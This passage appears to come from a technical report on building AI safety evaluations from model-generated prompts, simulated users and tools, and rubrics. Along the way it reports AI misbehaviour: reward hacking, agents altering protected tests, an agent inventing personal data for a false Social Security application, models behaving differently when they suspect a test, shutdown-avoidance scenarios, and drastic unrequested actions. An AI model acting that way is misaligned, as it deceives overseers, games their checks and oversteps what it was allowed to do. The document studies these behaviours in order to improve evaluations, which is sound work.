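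Many synthetic test sets have no direct link to real requests. In *Beyond Binary Labels* (2026), models wrote every prompt and reply, and the researchers used no real conversations, which protects privacy. People may still find such items convincing. Raters gave the generated scenarios in *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) 4.10 out of 5 for realism. But realistic situations can be rare, so that rating doesn't show that models would fail as often in ordinary use as they do on the test.

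Some developers avoid the problem by starting from real conversations. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes tests in which a new model continues anonymised conversations from a live product. Models suspect they are being tested about as often in these conversations as in normal use. The method works well for claims about ordinary users, but the sample may contain very few of the rare, serious requests.

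The Swahili evaluator can already compare human-written and generated prompts, because people wrote 400 of the prompts. Suppose the judge flagged 60 replies to those (15%) and 65 replies to the 600 generated ones (10.8%). The gap is 4.2 points with a standard error of 2.2, so chance could just about explain it. But the mix of prompts still affects the decision. If these rates held and the test had contained 100 human-written prompts and 900 generated ones, the overall rate would have been 11.25%, and the model would have passed because the limit is 12%.

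### Tests that favour the model that wrote them

A generated test may be easier for its own generator than for other models. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, call this self-bias and measure it in two steps. They first divide a model's score on a test by the average score of a group of reference models, which adjusts for the test's difficulty. They then subtract the result on a human-written test from the result on the test that the model generated:

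self-bias = (own score / reference average) on the generated test − (own score / reference average) on the human-written test.

For example, suppose a model scores 66% on its own questions and 70% on human-written ones, while the reference models average 60% and 70%. The ratios of its score to their average are 1.10 and 1.00, so the self-bias is 0.10.

Yuan and colleagues had seven models generate tests and found an average self-bias of 0.103 in maths and 0.058 in language understanding. They then measured three possible causes separately:

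| Cause | How they isolated it | Maths | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | Human-written questions with the model's own answer key | 0.092 | 0.055 |
| Choice of topics | The model's questions, which another model reworded and answered | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Style | Human-written questions in the model's wording | 0.021 | 0.006 |

The effects overlap, so their sum is more than the total. Wrong labels matter most because a model that puts a wrong answer in the answer key often gives the same answer when it takes the test, and the test counts it as right. The figures for topics are less certain because OpenAI's o3-mini reworded and answered the questions, which people would ideally have done.

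Human-written tests can also favor some models. Some models scored relatively badly on all the generated tests, and Yuan and colleagues traced this to human-written questions in those models' training data. Training on these questions had raised the models' scores on the human-written test, so the generated tests looked biased against them.

The size of the effect doesn't carry over to refusal tests. Most red-team prompts have the same answer key, "refuse", so the largest cause of the effect mostly disappears. It can return in tests that mix harmful and harmless requests. If a model labels a harmless medical question as dangerous when writing the test, then refuses the question when taking it, the test counts an unnecessary refusal as correct. The choice of topics could matter more in safety tests, since a model may avoid writing about things it has learned to refuse, but we can't tell how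 much more from the maths results.

*When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) studied tests without an answer key. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote texts in languages such as Bemba and Aymara, and all three translated every text into English. An independent program scored the translations. In the ranking of the three models, each placed 0.09 to 0.24 places higher on its own texts than on the others' texts. This advantage grew when the model also judged the translations.

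The generators had instructions to vary the topic, length and style, but each model's texts still resembled one another more than they resembled the other models' texts. Choosing a more varied subset reduced the bias but did not remove it. Xu and colleagues attribute the effect largely to the models' limited command of these languages, and found much less variation between models' styles in languages with a lot of training data. This is an extra reason to use several generators when models write prompts directly in a less common language.

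Yuan and colleagues also got good results by mixing generators. Their full method combines topics from several models, has the models reword one another's questions and correct one another's answer keys, and gives more weight to the generators whose results agree best with the combined test. It reduced self-bias from 0.113 to 0.009 on average and raised the correlation with human-written tests from 0.655 to 0.833. Most of the reduction in self-bias came from simply combining the generators' questions. The self-bias of this simple mix stayed at 0.021 when the test was made four times as large.

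For the Swahili test, the evaluator could divide the 600 items among generators from three developers and report a failure rate for each generator's items. If possible, none of the generators should come from the target model's developer.

### What educational testers do with new items

Educational testers also use models to write exam questions, and they have an established procedure for finding the bad ones. Subject experts review each draft question. Students then answer it in a pilot, and the testers calculate how difficult it is, whether stronger students answer it correctly more often, and whether it works the same way in different groups. They remove questions that fail these checks.

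*Automated item evaluation* (Maeda and Lu, 2026) examined 52,759 English and maths items from a large US school testing programme, which had permanently rejected 34% of them. The programme rejected 14% of all the items before the pilot and another 20% during or after it, which is almost a quarter of the items that reached the pilot. The reasons included poor statistics, faulty content and possible bias, though some had nothing to do with quality, such as problems with the data. Even so, items clearly need to be tried out as well as read.

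Maeda and Lu also trained a model to predict rejection from an item's text. At a strict setting, it caught 91% of the rejected maths items but passed only 56% of the good ones. The programme had rejected 39% of its maths items, so 1,000 drafts would include 390 bad ones. The filter would remove 355 of those along with 268 good items, leaving 377 items, of which 35, or about 9%, would be bad. This trade-off is worthwhile when a generator can easily replace the lost items.

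Applying this to safety calls for caution because the filter was poor at finding problems of bias, sensitivity and fairness, which are closer to the judgements a safety reviewer has to make. It was also more likely to reject difficult items, so relying on it could make a test easier. Maeda and Lu add that filters which compare new items with existing ones may reject good items just because they are different.

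### Finding faulty items from the pattern of replies

Safety evaluators can expose faulty test items by running them on many models and comparing the results. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) starts from the usual practice of reporting one average score per model. If that average captures everything the test measures about a model, the items must all measure a single tendency. A model with more of that tendency should then be more likely to pass every item, so results on any two items should be positively correlated across models. An item that correlates negatively with the others is suspect.

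Suppose an evaluator runs a prompt on 40 models and divides them by their results on the other prompts. Of the 20 safer models, 6 refuse this prompt, while 16 of the 20 less safe models refuse it. The correlation between being in the safer half and refusing is

(6 × 4 − 14 × 16) / √(20 × 20 × 22 × 18) = −200 / 398 ≈ −0.50.

The safer models may be better at recognising that the prompt is harmless, or the judge may be misreading their replies. As with DIF, a person has to read the prompt and some of the replies to find out.

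Truong and colleagues used a related correlation to choose the 50 most suspicious items in each of nine benchmarks. Experts confirmed serious flaws in up to 84% of the items chosen from a benchmark. In the safety benchmark AIR-Bench, one prompt used Australian slang to request a story about a scheming South Asian "bird", meaning a woman. Models that missed the slang wrote about actual birds, avoided the ethnic stereotype and scored better. A label check could easily pass this prompt, because a checker who knows the slang would correctly judge the request harmful.

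Correcting such faults can change how models rank. On a revised version of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-last place to second. Truong and colleagues found problems with about 30 of GSM8K's first 100 questions. In nearly all of them, the automatic grader rejected a correct answer, such as "$7.00" instead of "$7".

*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) presents a method specifically for finding wrong answer keys. The method fits two curves to each item, one in which the strongest models always match the key and one in which they never do. If the second curve fits better, the key is probably wrong. The method was applied to results from 114 models on seven benchmarks, and 95% of the 200 most suspicious items had wrong keys, excluding items with no clear answer. GPT-5.4 decided which keys were wrong by combining several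 models' opinions, so an error common to strong models could affect both the method and the check on it.

Some of the wrong answer keys came from older datasets, and a single mistake sometimes appeared in many generated variants. Generators that start from old prompts can spread errors in the same way. An evaluator who finds one bad item should check other items from the same source.

These methods need a varied group of models, because small groups of similar models give less reliable flags. Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations, but they had only 41 for AIR-Bench. The methods also miss any fault that affects all models alike. If every model misunderstands a prompt in the same way, the prompt's results look normal or don't vary at all.

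### How filtering can narrow the test

These statistics assume that a test measures a single tendency, which can fail in safety tests because safety may not be one. Stewart and colleagues found several tendencies in HarmBench. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that good items can have negative correlations when a test measures more than one property. A model that reliably refuses to help with fraud may handle self-harm badly, and if most of the test is about fraud, the self-harm prompts will look faulty.

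In the earlier example, a chat model fails on 30% of self-harm requests, which make up a fifth of the test, and on 5% of the rest, so its overall failure rate is 10%. If the test has 1,000 prompts and a filter removes 100 of the 200 about self-harm, the failure rate on the remaining 900 is (30 + 40) / 900, or 7.8%. The rate falls even though the model hasn't changed, because self-harm requests, where the model is weakest, now make up a smaller share of the test.

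Near-duplicates make this worse. Prompts that repeat the same idea produce similar results, so they look like excellent items, and enough of them will dominate the total score. An unusual prompt whose results differ from theirs then looks faulty. An evaluator should merge duplicates before calculating any statistics.

Filtering prompts by difficulty changes what the score means. *Implicit Intelligence* (2026), a test of how well agents handle unstated requirements, kept a scenario only if at least one leading model failed it and at least one passed. SafetyFlow similarly dropped prompts that drew no harmful reply from any of its models. Suppose all the models in a pilot refuse the same 700 of 1,000 prompts, and the target model fails on 1% of those and 30% of the other 300. Its failure rate is 9.7% on the full set and 30% on the filtered one.

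The filtered test is better for telling models apart, but it no longer estimates how often a model fails on the original range of requests. Land and Bikel had to exclude 1,685 items from their analysis because every generative model gave the same answer, and a large share of these were safety items. Such items don't show which model is safer, but they still belong in the score if the evaluator wants to claim a failure rate.

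An evaluator can still use these statistics to decide which prompts to read first, and remove a prompt only when a reviewer finds a fault in its content or scoring. As with filters for translated prompts, the evaluator should count the removals in each category. If the Swahili model scores 12.5% before the removals and 11% after, its release depends on whether the reviewers were right to remove those prompts, so another Swahili speaker should check them.

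## Simulating the users and tools around the tested model

In a simulated conversation, a model may play a customer, write the system prompt (the target model's standing instructions) and invent what the target model's tools return. It writes each message in response to what the target model has just done, so an evaluator cannot read and correct the messages before the test begins, as they could with prewritten prompts, and two target models never face quite the same test.

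Anthropic has two tools of this kind. Petri, released in October 2025, is for exploration. A researcher gives an "auditor" model a short instruction, and the auditor improvises a scenario to see whether anything worrying happens. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. Bloom, released in December 2025, measures how often one chosen behaviour appears.

### Bloom's four stages

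Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, start from a "seed", which contains a description of the behaviour, settings such as the length of the conversation, and sometimes example transcripts. Models then do the rest:

1. Understanding: a model reads the description and writes a fuller account of how the behaviour appears and why it matters. The later stages reuse this account.
2. Ideation: a model invents scenarios, each with a situation, a user, a system prompt and an example of how the behaviour might appear.
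3. Rollout: a model acts out each scenario, playing the user and any tools. It stops at the turn limit, or earlier if it decides that the target model has shown the behaviour.
4. Judgment: a judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for the behaviour, and another model summarises the whole set.

The main result is the elicitation rate, the share of transcripts that score 7 or more. A mistake in the first stage can affect every later stage. If the description of "leaking private data" mentions only passwords, the scenarios may contain no medical records, and the judge may miss a leaked diagnosis.

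### How Gupta and colleagues validated it

Nobody knows the true rate of most of these behaviours, so Bloom's rates can't be checked against it. Gupta and colleagues used known-groups validation instead, which means giving a test to groups that ought to differ. A psychologist might give a new depression questionnaire to patients with depression and to healthy people.

For each of ten traits, such as flattery, the researchers used a system prompt to make a Claude model show the trait. They ran 50 conversations with this altered model and 50 with the ordinary one, three times over, and hid the system prompt from the rollout model and the judge. Bloom separated the two models for every trait except self-promotion. The researchers read the self-promotion transcripts and found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as much as the altered one.

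They also scored 40 transcripts by hand and compared the scores with those of 11 judge models. Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with a rank correlation of 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 0.75. With only 40 transcripts, the 95% interval around 0.86 runs from roughly 0.73 to 0.93. The 0.86 probably overstates the judge's agreement with human scores slightly, because it is the highest of 11 correlations and the researchers had refined the judge's instructions by studying these two models' mistakes.

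A rank correlation also doesn't detect whether a judge scores consistently higher or lower than people do. A judge that added one point to every human score would have a perfect correlation, but it would turn every 6 into a 7 and raise the elicitation rate. Opus 4.1 agreed with people most consistently on the lowest and highest scores, so this bias is less of a concern in clear cases than in borderline ones.

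### What detecting a planted trait proves

Known-groups validation shows that a test can detect a trait, but not how often the trait appears in real use. Suppose the Swahili evaluator builds a similar test for an agent that answers customers' email. An altered agent leaks private data in 80% of the simulated conversations and the ordinary agent in 10%. The test distinguishes the two agents, but the 10% is a share of scenarios that a model designed to invite leaks. If one real conversation in 500 offers a similar opportunity and the ordinary agent behaves the same way, it will leak data in 0.02% of real conversations.

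Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) likewise says that Petri's scores are mainly useful for comparing models, because their absolute size depends on how many scenarios could plausibly produce the behaviour, a number it calls "largely arbitrary".

Planted traits are also likely to be stronger than natural ones. A model with a standing instruction to flatter people will flatter them in most conversations, so the trait is fairly easy to detect. If the altered model showed the trait in only 10% of conversations and the ordinary model never did, fifty conversations with each would typically give five cases against none, just short of statistical significance (p = 0.056). An evaluator who needs to detect rare behaviour should therefore plant a weak version of the trait too.

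Bloom's validation is also somewhat circular. Gupta and colleagues used the same description to instruct the altered model and to seed the test. If the description leaves out an important form of the behaviour, the altered model is unlikely to show it and the scenarios are unlikely to elicit it, but the test will still distinguish the altered model well from the unaltered one.

### How much the simulating model matters

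Known-groups tests are especially useful for comparing simulating models, because the evaluator knows that the trait is present. Gupta and colleagues gave four simulating models the same scenarios for three of the traits and kept the same judge. One trait was "increasing pep", which means becoming more cheerful as a conversation goes on. The altered and ordinary models' scores differed by about 1 point on the ten-point scale when GPT-5 was the simulating model, and by about 6 points with the others. An evaluator who had used only GPT-5 could have concluded that the altered model barely had the trait.

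The researchers' impression was that GPT-5 simulated complex technical settings best, while Opus 4.1 was better at drawing out behaviour in conversation. A simulator should therefore pass a known-groups test for the behaviour and setting the evaluator plans to use it for.

Petri's results vary in a similar way. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) tested two target models for reward hacking, which here means using a workaround to "complete" an impossible coding task. They used two auditors and varied the material the auditors could consult. Each figure below is an average score from 1 to 10 over about 20 conversations, each scored by three judges.

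| Auditor | Target model | No extra material | A real codebase | Transcripts from a related benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.7 | 1.4 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok 4.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3.9 | 1.8 | 7.0 |
| Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5 | 4.8 | 1.3 | 9.1 |

Grok 4.5's score as a target ranges from 1.3 to 9.1, although the model did not change. Comparisons between the target models are also unstable. They tie when GPT-5.6 Sol audits them without extra material, but Grok 4.5 does clearly worse when Grok 4.5 is the auditor and has the transcripts.

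The transcripts came with a summary of the benchmark, and Slater and colleagues found that the summary alone produced most of the increase. The summary probably gave the auditor ideas for provoking the behaviour. The increase disappeared when the researchers described reward hacking differently, and neither the transcripts nor the summary had a consistent effect on the other two behaviours they tested. They recommend piloting a Petri study with several auditors.

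### Simulated users and real people

*Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) points out that few studies had directly compared simulated users with people. Two larger comparisons followed in 2026. Both used τ-bench, a test in which an agent handles customer-service requests, and measured whether the agent completed the task rather than whether it behaved safely.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people playing the customer in 165 tasks with 31 simulators. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. Most general-purpose simulators made the agent look better than it did with people. These simulators were more polite than people and gave more information at the start. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's.

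*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that changing only the model that played the user moved the agent's success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%. The study then selected 18 tasks, three at each of six success rates with simulated users (0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%), so the simulated average was 50%. With people in the United States as the users, the average was 45.2%, an apparently small difference.

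But large errors in opposite directions had partly cancelled out. On tasks where the agent always failed with simulated users, it succeeded with 30.8% of people. On tasks where it succeeded with 60% of simulated users, it succeeded with 39.0% of people. The average gap between the simulated and human success rates, ignoring direction, was 15.1 points. Some of the first difference may be chance, because the researchers chose those tasks for having failed in every simulated run. Chance is less likely to explain the second, because the agent's simulated success rate on the full set of tasks was 67.8%, so repeating the runs would tend to raise the 60% rate towards that figure.

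The gap also depended on who the users were. It was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. It was 15.6 points for young adults in Kenya, but they took the test in English, so this is weak evidence of how well a model would imitate Swahili speakers.

Telling a simulator to behave more like a person has had mixed results. Seshadri and colleagues reduced the gap for some groups by limiting politeness. Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini a persona based on their findings. Some of its habits became more human, but its overall resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. They advise evaluators to run the full test with simulators, repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks with people, and report whether the conclusions hold.

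In a safety test, it is harder to predict whether a simulated user's errors will raise or lower the failure rate. A simulated user who openly states a harmful purpose makes the request easier to refuse, which lowers the rate. A simulated user may also keep pushing long after most people would have given up, which raises it.

### Scenarios that lead the target model towards the behaviour

A rollout model that tries to produce a behaviour and stops when it succeeds resembles an attacker more than an ordinary user. Extra turns can also raise the failure rate, just as extra attack attempts do. If a target model has an independent 5% chance of misbehaving in each turn, it will misbehave at least once in 23% of five-turn conversations and 54% of fifteen-turn ones. But longer conversations don't always raise the failure rate. Gupta and colleagues found that models tended to show less bias in their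 own favour after the first turn, because they had a chance to reconsider.

Petri's auditor can also go back to an earlier point in a conversation and try a different approach, which creates several branches. If the target model misbehaves in one of three branches, the failure rate is 100% if any failure counts against the whole conversation, 33% if each branch is scored separately, and 0% if only the last branch counts and the model behaved well in it. Evaluators should report which rule they used.

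A more basic problem is that the simulated user may ask for the behaviour being tested. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, tested whether a coding agent would alter a test that it had been told to leave alone. Their judge did not count a case if the simulated user had given permission, changed the instruction or insisted that the tests pass at any cost. Without this rule, the score would partly measure the behaviour of the auditor, the model that simulates the user.

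### When the target model recognises the test

A target model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would in real use, which makes it look safer than it is. It may also behave worse because it thinks its actions have no real consequences. In a government-run exercise, an agent invented personal data for a false US Social Security number application and described the task as a simulation that people should use responsibly.

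Evaluators can count how often the target model mentions a test, but a model can suspect one without mentioning it. They can also show a judge pairs of transcripts, one simulated and one real, and ask which is more realistic. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the simulated transcript, and it would be about 50% if the judge could not tell them apart. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* treats spoken suspicion as a lower bound on awareness and the ability to tell transcripts apart as closer to an upper bound, which leaves unspoken awareness unmeasured.

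By this measure, most simulations are easy to recognise. Kissane and colleagues found an average win rate of 4.6% for Petri's coding scenarios, which rose to 32.8% when the auditor could draw on real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases. These materials helped much less when the situation itself was suspicious. In a scenario where an agent could prevent its own shutdown, the win rate stayed near zero until the researchers rewrote the story. It then reached 15.0%, or 19.3% with the real materials.

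*Improving Evaluation Realism* instead had a copy of the target model criticise each of the auditor's messages and choose the most realistic version. This raised the win rate from 10% to 26% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 1% to 6% for GPT-5.5. The method also gave the target model some influence over its own test, although the researchers saw no sign that any model tried to exploit this.

Win rates depend on the real transcripts used for comparison. If those are all routine, a judge can pick out the test because something goes wrong in it. To address this, *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) uses 30 real sessions for comparison, 10 of which contain misbehaviour. Its audits continue real sessions, so it can also check whether each continuation is less realistic than the session it came from. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating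 Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) also starts from real conversations, but an evaluator preparing a first release in Swahili may have none.

Greater realism has not changed behaviour in a consistent direction. Kissane and colleagues found no significant change in how often Sonnet 4.5 cheated. In Slater and colleagues' study, a real codebase sharply reduced reward hacking when Grok 4.5 was the auditor, which was also when the judges found the conversations more realistic than before. The target models may have behaved better because the work looked real, or the codebase may have restricted the auditor's choice of scenarios.

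More realistic scenarios can also give the tested model different opportunities to misbehave. In *Improving Evaluation Realism*, Sonnet 4.6 often refused blunt harmful requests but went along with harm that was part of routine work. GPT-5.5's worst scores had come largely from drastic steps, such as emailing a regulator when no responsible person was available. The realistic versions no longer created that situation, and GPT-5.5's score improved.

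Sometimes the target model doesn't notice the opportunity to misbehave. Anthropic rewrote Petri's scenarios and added a filter for implausible messages, and together these changes reduced how often Claude models voiced suspicion of being tested by a median of 47.3%. Several target models then took fewer unrequested actions, probably because some had overlooked the less obvious opportunities. If an agent misuses 20% of the opportunities it notices, and it notices one in 50 of 100 conversations instead of 90, its failure rate falls from 18% to 10% without any change in its behaviour. Evaluators should therefore count how often the target model reached the opportunity and also report the failure rate among those conversations.

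### Invented tools and hand-written ones

When a model invents a tool's output, that output has to be consistent with everything the model has already invented. A simulated mailbox might show three messages and later four, although none has arrived. The agent may then stop because of the apparent fault, which can look like caution, or realise that the mailbox isn't real. More detailed environments can make it harder to keep outputs consistent. When Kissane and colleagues used borrowed codebases, the transcripts looked less artificially tidy, but contradictions between tool outputs became slightly more common.

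*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on tests by government-backed institutes and offices from Asia, Europe, Africa, Australia and Canada. One part tested two agents for fraud and leaks of sensitive information, with 156 tasks in each of nine languages, including Swahili. Some tasks came from tests with imitated tools, such as ToolEmu. The organisers wrote fixed tools by hand instead, because they wanted to compare languages and invented outputs would have varied from run to run.

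With fixed tools, an agent that makes the same request twice gets the same answer, so the simulator's improvisation can't explain a difference between the French and Swahili results. People can also inspect the tools before the test. But hand-written tools took work, and they handled only the requests their developers had foreseen. For example, the imitation GitHub search did not support a common way of searching by user that agents kept trying.

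Writing the tools by hand did not make them convincing either. In English alone, the organisers noticed at least two cases where one agent seemed aware of the simulation and five where the other did. Writing by hand also did not guarantee consistency across languages, because a translator might change a name in a task but not in the matching tool, which would then fail.

Such faults could lower the safety score. For ordinary requests that carried a hidden risk, the scoring rules counted an agent's inability to use the tools as a failure, even if it had done nothing unsafe. In English, agents failed about 30% of the harmless tasks for technical reasons, and the rate was similar in several other languages. The pass rates, 33% to 57% for one agent and 14% to 35% for the other, therefore reflect both safety and competence.

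Each pass rate also came from a single run. With 156 tasks and a pass rate of 46%, the 95% interval is about plus or minus eight points, so many of the differences between languages could be due to chance. Seah and colleagues therefore treat the exercise mainly as a study of methods.

They did not run the same tasks with both kinds of tool, so the effect of the change on the scores is unknown. The choice was still reasonable for comparing languages, because a tool imitated by a language model could behave differently in Swahili and make the agent look less safe there. Imitated tools are useful for a first search for dangerous behaviour, because a language model can imitate many more tools in much less time, and a person can check the failures found. An evaluator could also combine the two approaches by saving each imitated output, correcting it and reusing it whenever an agent makes the same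 request. The evaluator could then record broken tools separately from unsafe actions.

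## Writing the scoring rubric with a model

A safety test needs a rubric that defines which of the target model's behaviours count as failures, whether the evaluator uses fixed prompts or a simulated conversation. In the Swahili test, a model wrote the rubric from a one-page policy, so the published 12.5% depends on how accurately the rubric reflects the policy and how well the judge applied the rubric.

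### From criteria to a score

The simplest safety rubric has one criterion, such as "the reply gives usable help with a crime", and a reply that meets it is unsafe. Longer rubrics give each criterion a weight. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *RubricHub*, a collection of about 110,000 generated rubrics, use the standard formula:

score = total weight of the criteria that the reply meets / total weight of all criteria.

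A reply then counts as safe if its score reaches a pass mark. Suppose a rubric for dangerous advice has four criteria: the reply gives no usable steps (weight 5), explains the danger (3), suggests a safer source of help (3) and is polite (1). A reply that gives usable steps but meets the other three criteria scores 7/12, or 58%, so it counts as safe if the pass mark is 50%. Each criterion is sensible and the judge has marked every one correctly, so the fault lies in the weights and the pass mark. The evaluator can fix this by failing any reply that gives usable steps, whatever its total.

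### When the judge obeys a faulty rubric

A rubric error is a difference between the rubric and the policy it represents, while a judge error is a failure to apply the rubric as written. They need different remedies, because improving the judge only makes it follow a faulty rubric more closely.

Suppose the policy forbids usable instructions for dangerous acts, but the generated rubric counts a reply as unsafe only if it gives instructions "without warning of the danger". This wrongly excludes replies that give a warning and then the instructions. Careful reviewers would find 100 unsafe replies among the 1,000, including 40 that begin with a warning. Two judges, both more accurate than the original one, score all the replies with a complete rubric and then with the generated one.

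| | Complete rubric | Generated rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Both judges flag the reply | 95 | 55 |
| Only the first judge flags it | 5 | 5 |
| Only the second judge flags it | 5 | 5 |
| Neither flags it | 895 | 935 |
| Failure rate by either judge's count | 10% | 6% |
| Agreement between the judges | 99% | 99% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.94 | 0.91 |

The measured failure rate falls by two fifths, but agreement hardly changes. A model with a true failure rate of 15% would score 9% and pass the 12% limit if 40% of its unsafe replies also began with a warning. The error can also distort comparisons between models. A second model that also fails 10% of the time, but gives a warning in only a tenth of those replies, would score 9% and look less safe than the first, which scores 6%.

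Human labels don't reveal the omission if the labelers use the same rubric. The evaluator should therefore have specialists label a sample of replies twice, first by the policy and then by the rubric. If a specialist's two labels for a reply differ, the rubric is wrong, and if the judge's label differs from the specialist's rubric label, the judge is probably wrong.

Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, found a similar pattern in HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 medical conversations with 1,135 criteria written by physicians. Several models agreed closely when they graded replies, with kappas between 0.74 and 0.88. But when five models looked for faults in the rubrics, for 89% of the conversations a majority judged that the rubric lacked a criterion the prompt implied. That figure is uncertain, because the models agreed poorly about which rubrics had which faults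 (average kappas of 0.08 to 0.30) and no physician checked their judgments. Still, the results show that close agreement on grades is little evidence that the criteria are sound.

### How generated rubrics compare with human ones

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that replacing model-generated rubrics with human ones raised accuracy by 22 to 28 percentage points across seven judges. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the judge, accuracy rose from 57.8% to 84.9%, a gain of 27 points, or 47% in relative terms. A survey, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), gives the average improvement as 27%, a figure that refers to percentage points.

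RubricBench consists of 1,147 pairs of replies in which people have marked the better one. Two annotators wrote a rubric for each request without seeing the replies, and a senior reviewer merged their versions. The judge then chose between the replies without a rubric, with a rubric it had generated, and with the human rubric. Since the judge and the procedure stayed the same, the difference between the last two conditions measures the effect of the rubric.

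| DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy | No rubric | Generated rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| Safety pairs | 33.8% | 31.3% | 95.0% |

Guessing would give 50%. Without a rubric, the judge did worse than that because the researchers had deliberately chosen misleading pairs, such as those where the worse reply was much longer or better formatted. The gap would probably be smaller on ordinary replies. The 15% of errors that remained with human rubrics include some made by the judge. In one case, the judge noted that a reply failed an essential criterion and chose that reply anyway.

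The safety results are the most relevant here, but they cover only about 80 pairs. With other judges and methods, accuracy on these pairs was 25% to 39% with generated rubrics and 89% to 91% with human ones. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the human rubrics' explicit rules about when to refuse. The generated rubrics often treated a request as a job to complete. In one case, a user asked for code to convert every possible database query, which is impossible. The generated rubric rewarded a reply that claimed to do this and penalised one that honestly described the limits.

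A rubric for a harmful request could have the same flaw and reward complete instructions. The Swahili rubric is less likely to have it because its author worked from a policy that already requires refusal. The 64-point gap on safety pairs therefore points to a risk in rubrics written from the request alone, but it is a poor estimate of the error in rubrics written from a policy.

Generating more rubrics did not close the gap. GPT-4o mini's accuracy was 48.0% with four rubrics and 46.8% with 32. The five generation methods recovered between 26% and 54% of the human criteria, and more than half of the criteria each method wrote matched no human criterion. Some of those extra criteria may still have been useful, since the annotators could have missed them.

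*Learning to Judge* (Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi, 2026) examines how criteria vary between models. In its framework, GER-Eval, five models wrote criteria for dialogues, summaries and replies to instructions, then used them to score texts. For biomedical summaries, all of GPT-4o's distinct criteria matched a human criterion, compared with a third of Qwen2.5's. Each model wrote only five to eight criteria per dataset, so a single criterion can change these shares a lot. Models were fairly consistent when they applied their own criteria, but different models agreed much less with one another.

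Chen and colleagues conclude from this that generating one rubric and applying it to all models is a flawed method. That goes too far for safety tests, which need a common rubric to compare target models fairly. GER-Eval's results are more relevant to choosing a judge, because a judge may interpret a criterion differently from the model that wrote it. Those results also concern writing quality and models from 2024, so the evaluator should try out the rubric with the judge that will score the test.

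### Eight faults to look for

*RIFT* (Qi, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) gives the most useful checklist of rubric faults. Three experts examined 85 human-written and generated rubrics in four rounds, revising the list until they found no new kinds of fault. The examples in the table below apply the list's eight categories to the Swahili test, and the last two columns give the share of rubrics in which the experts found each fault.

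| Fault | Example | Human rubrics | Generated rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective | "The reply is too detailed", with no standard for "too" | 53% | 87% |
| Bundled | "Refuses and explains the danger" as a single criterion | 26% | 60% |
| Ungrounded | "Names a banned chemical", with no list of banned chemicals | 42% | 47% |
| Misaligned or rigid | Any mention of forgery counts as a failure | 63% | 20% |
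| Missing criterion | Nothing covers instructions that follow a warning | 47% | 37% |
| Redundant | Two criteria both penalise naming a supplier | 26% | 23% |
| Low signal | "The reply is in Swahili", which nearly every reply meets | 21% | 40% |
| Easily gamed | Any reply with a warning passes | 0% | 13% |

The percentages appear to come from only 19 human and 30 generated rubrics. If so, nine of the 19 human rubrics and 11 of the 30 generated ones had missing criteria, a difference that could easily be chance. The experts agreed with one another fairly well, with an average kappa of 0.64.

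Chen and colleagues also report that automatic checks for these faults reached an F1 score of at most 0.86. That score was for subjective wording, which almost three quarters of the rubrics had, so a checker that flagged every rubric would have scored about 0.85. GPT-5.2 scored 0.69 for missing criteria and zero for easily gamed rubrics. These two faults matter most for false assurance, so a model's approval of a rubric is weak evidence that the rubric is complete.

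Dixit and Hosseini tested the effect on scores of only one of the eight, bundling. They split each bundled criterion into equal parts, kept the total points the same and had the same model grade the same replies again. Splitting "at least one of the following" criteria lowered scores by 8 to 16 points in the affected HealthBench Professional conversations, because a reply that met one part no longer earned full credit. Splitting "all of the following" criteria raised them by 19 points in one comparison, because replies could now earn partial credit.

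The ranking of six models stayed the same, and with a common grader the net change over the whole test was at most three points, which is still enough to affect a claim that depends on a fixed limit. The effect also reverses for criteria that deduct points, which are common in safety rubrics. If a criterion deducts ten points for "at least one" of five dangerous statements, splitting it into five reduces the penalty for one statement to two points. A single statement may be enough to hurt someone, so the unsplit version is probably right. The experiment shows that the structure affects the score, but not which structure is better.

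### Bringing generated rubrics closer to expert ones

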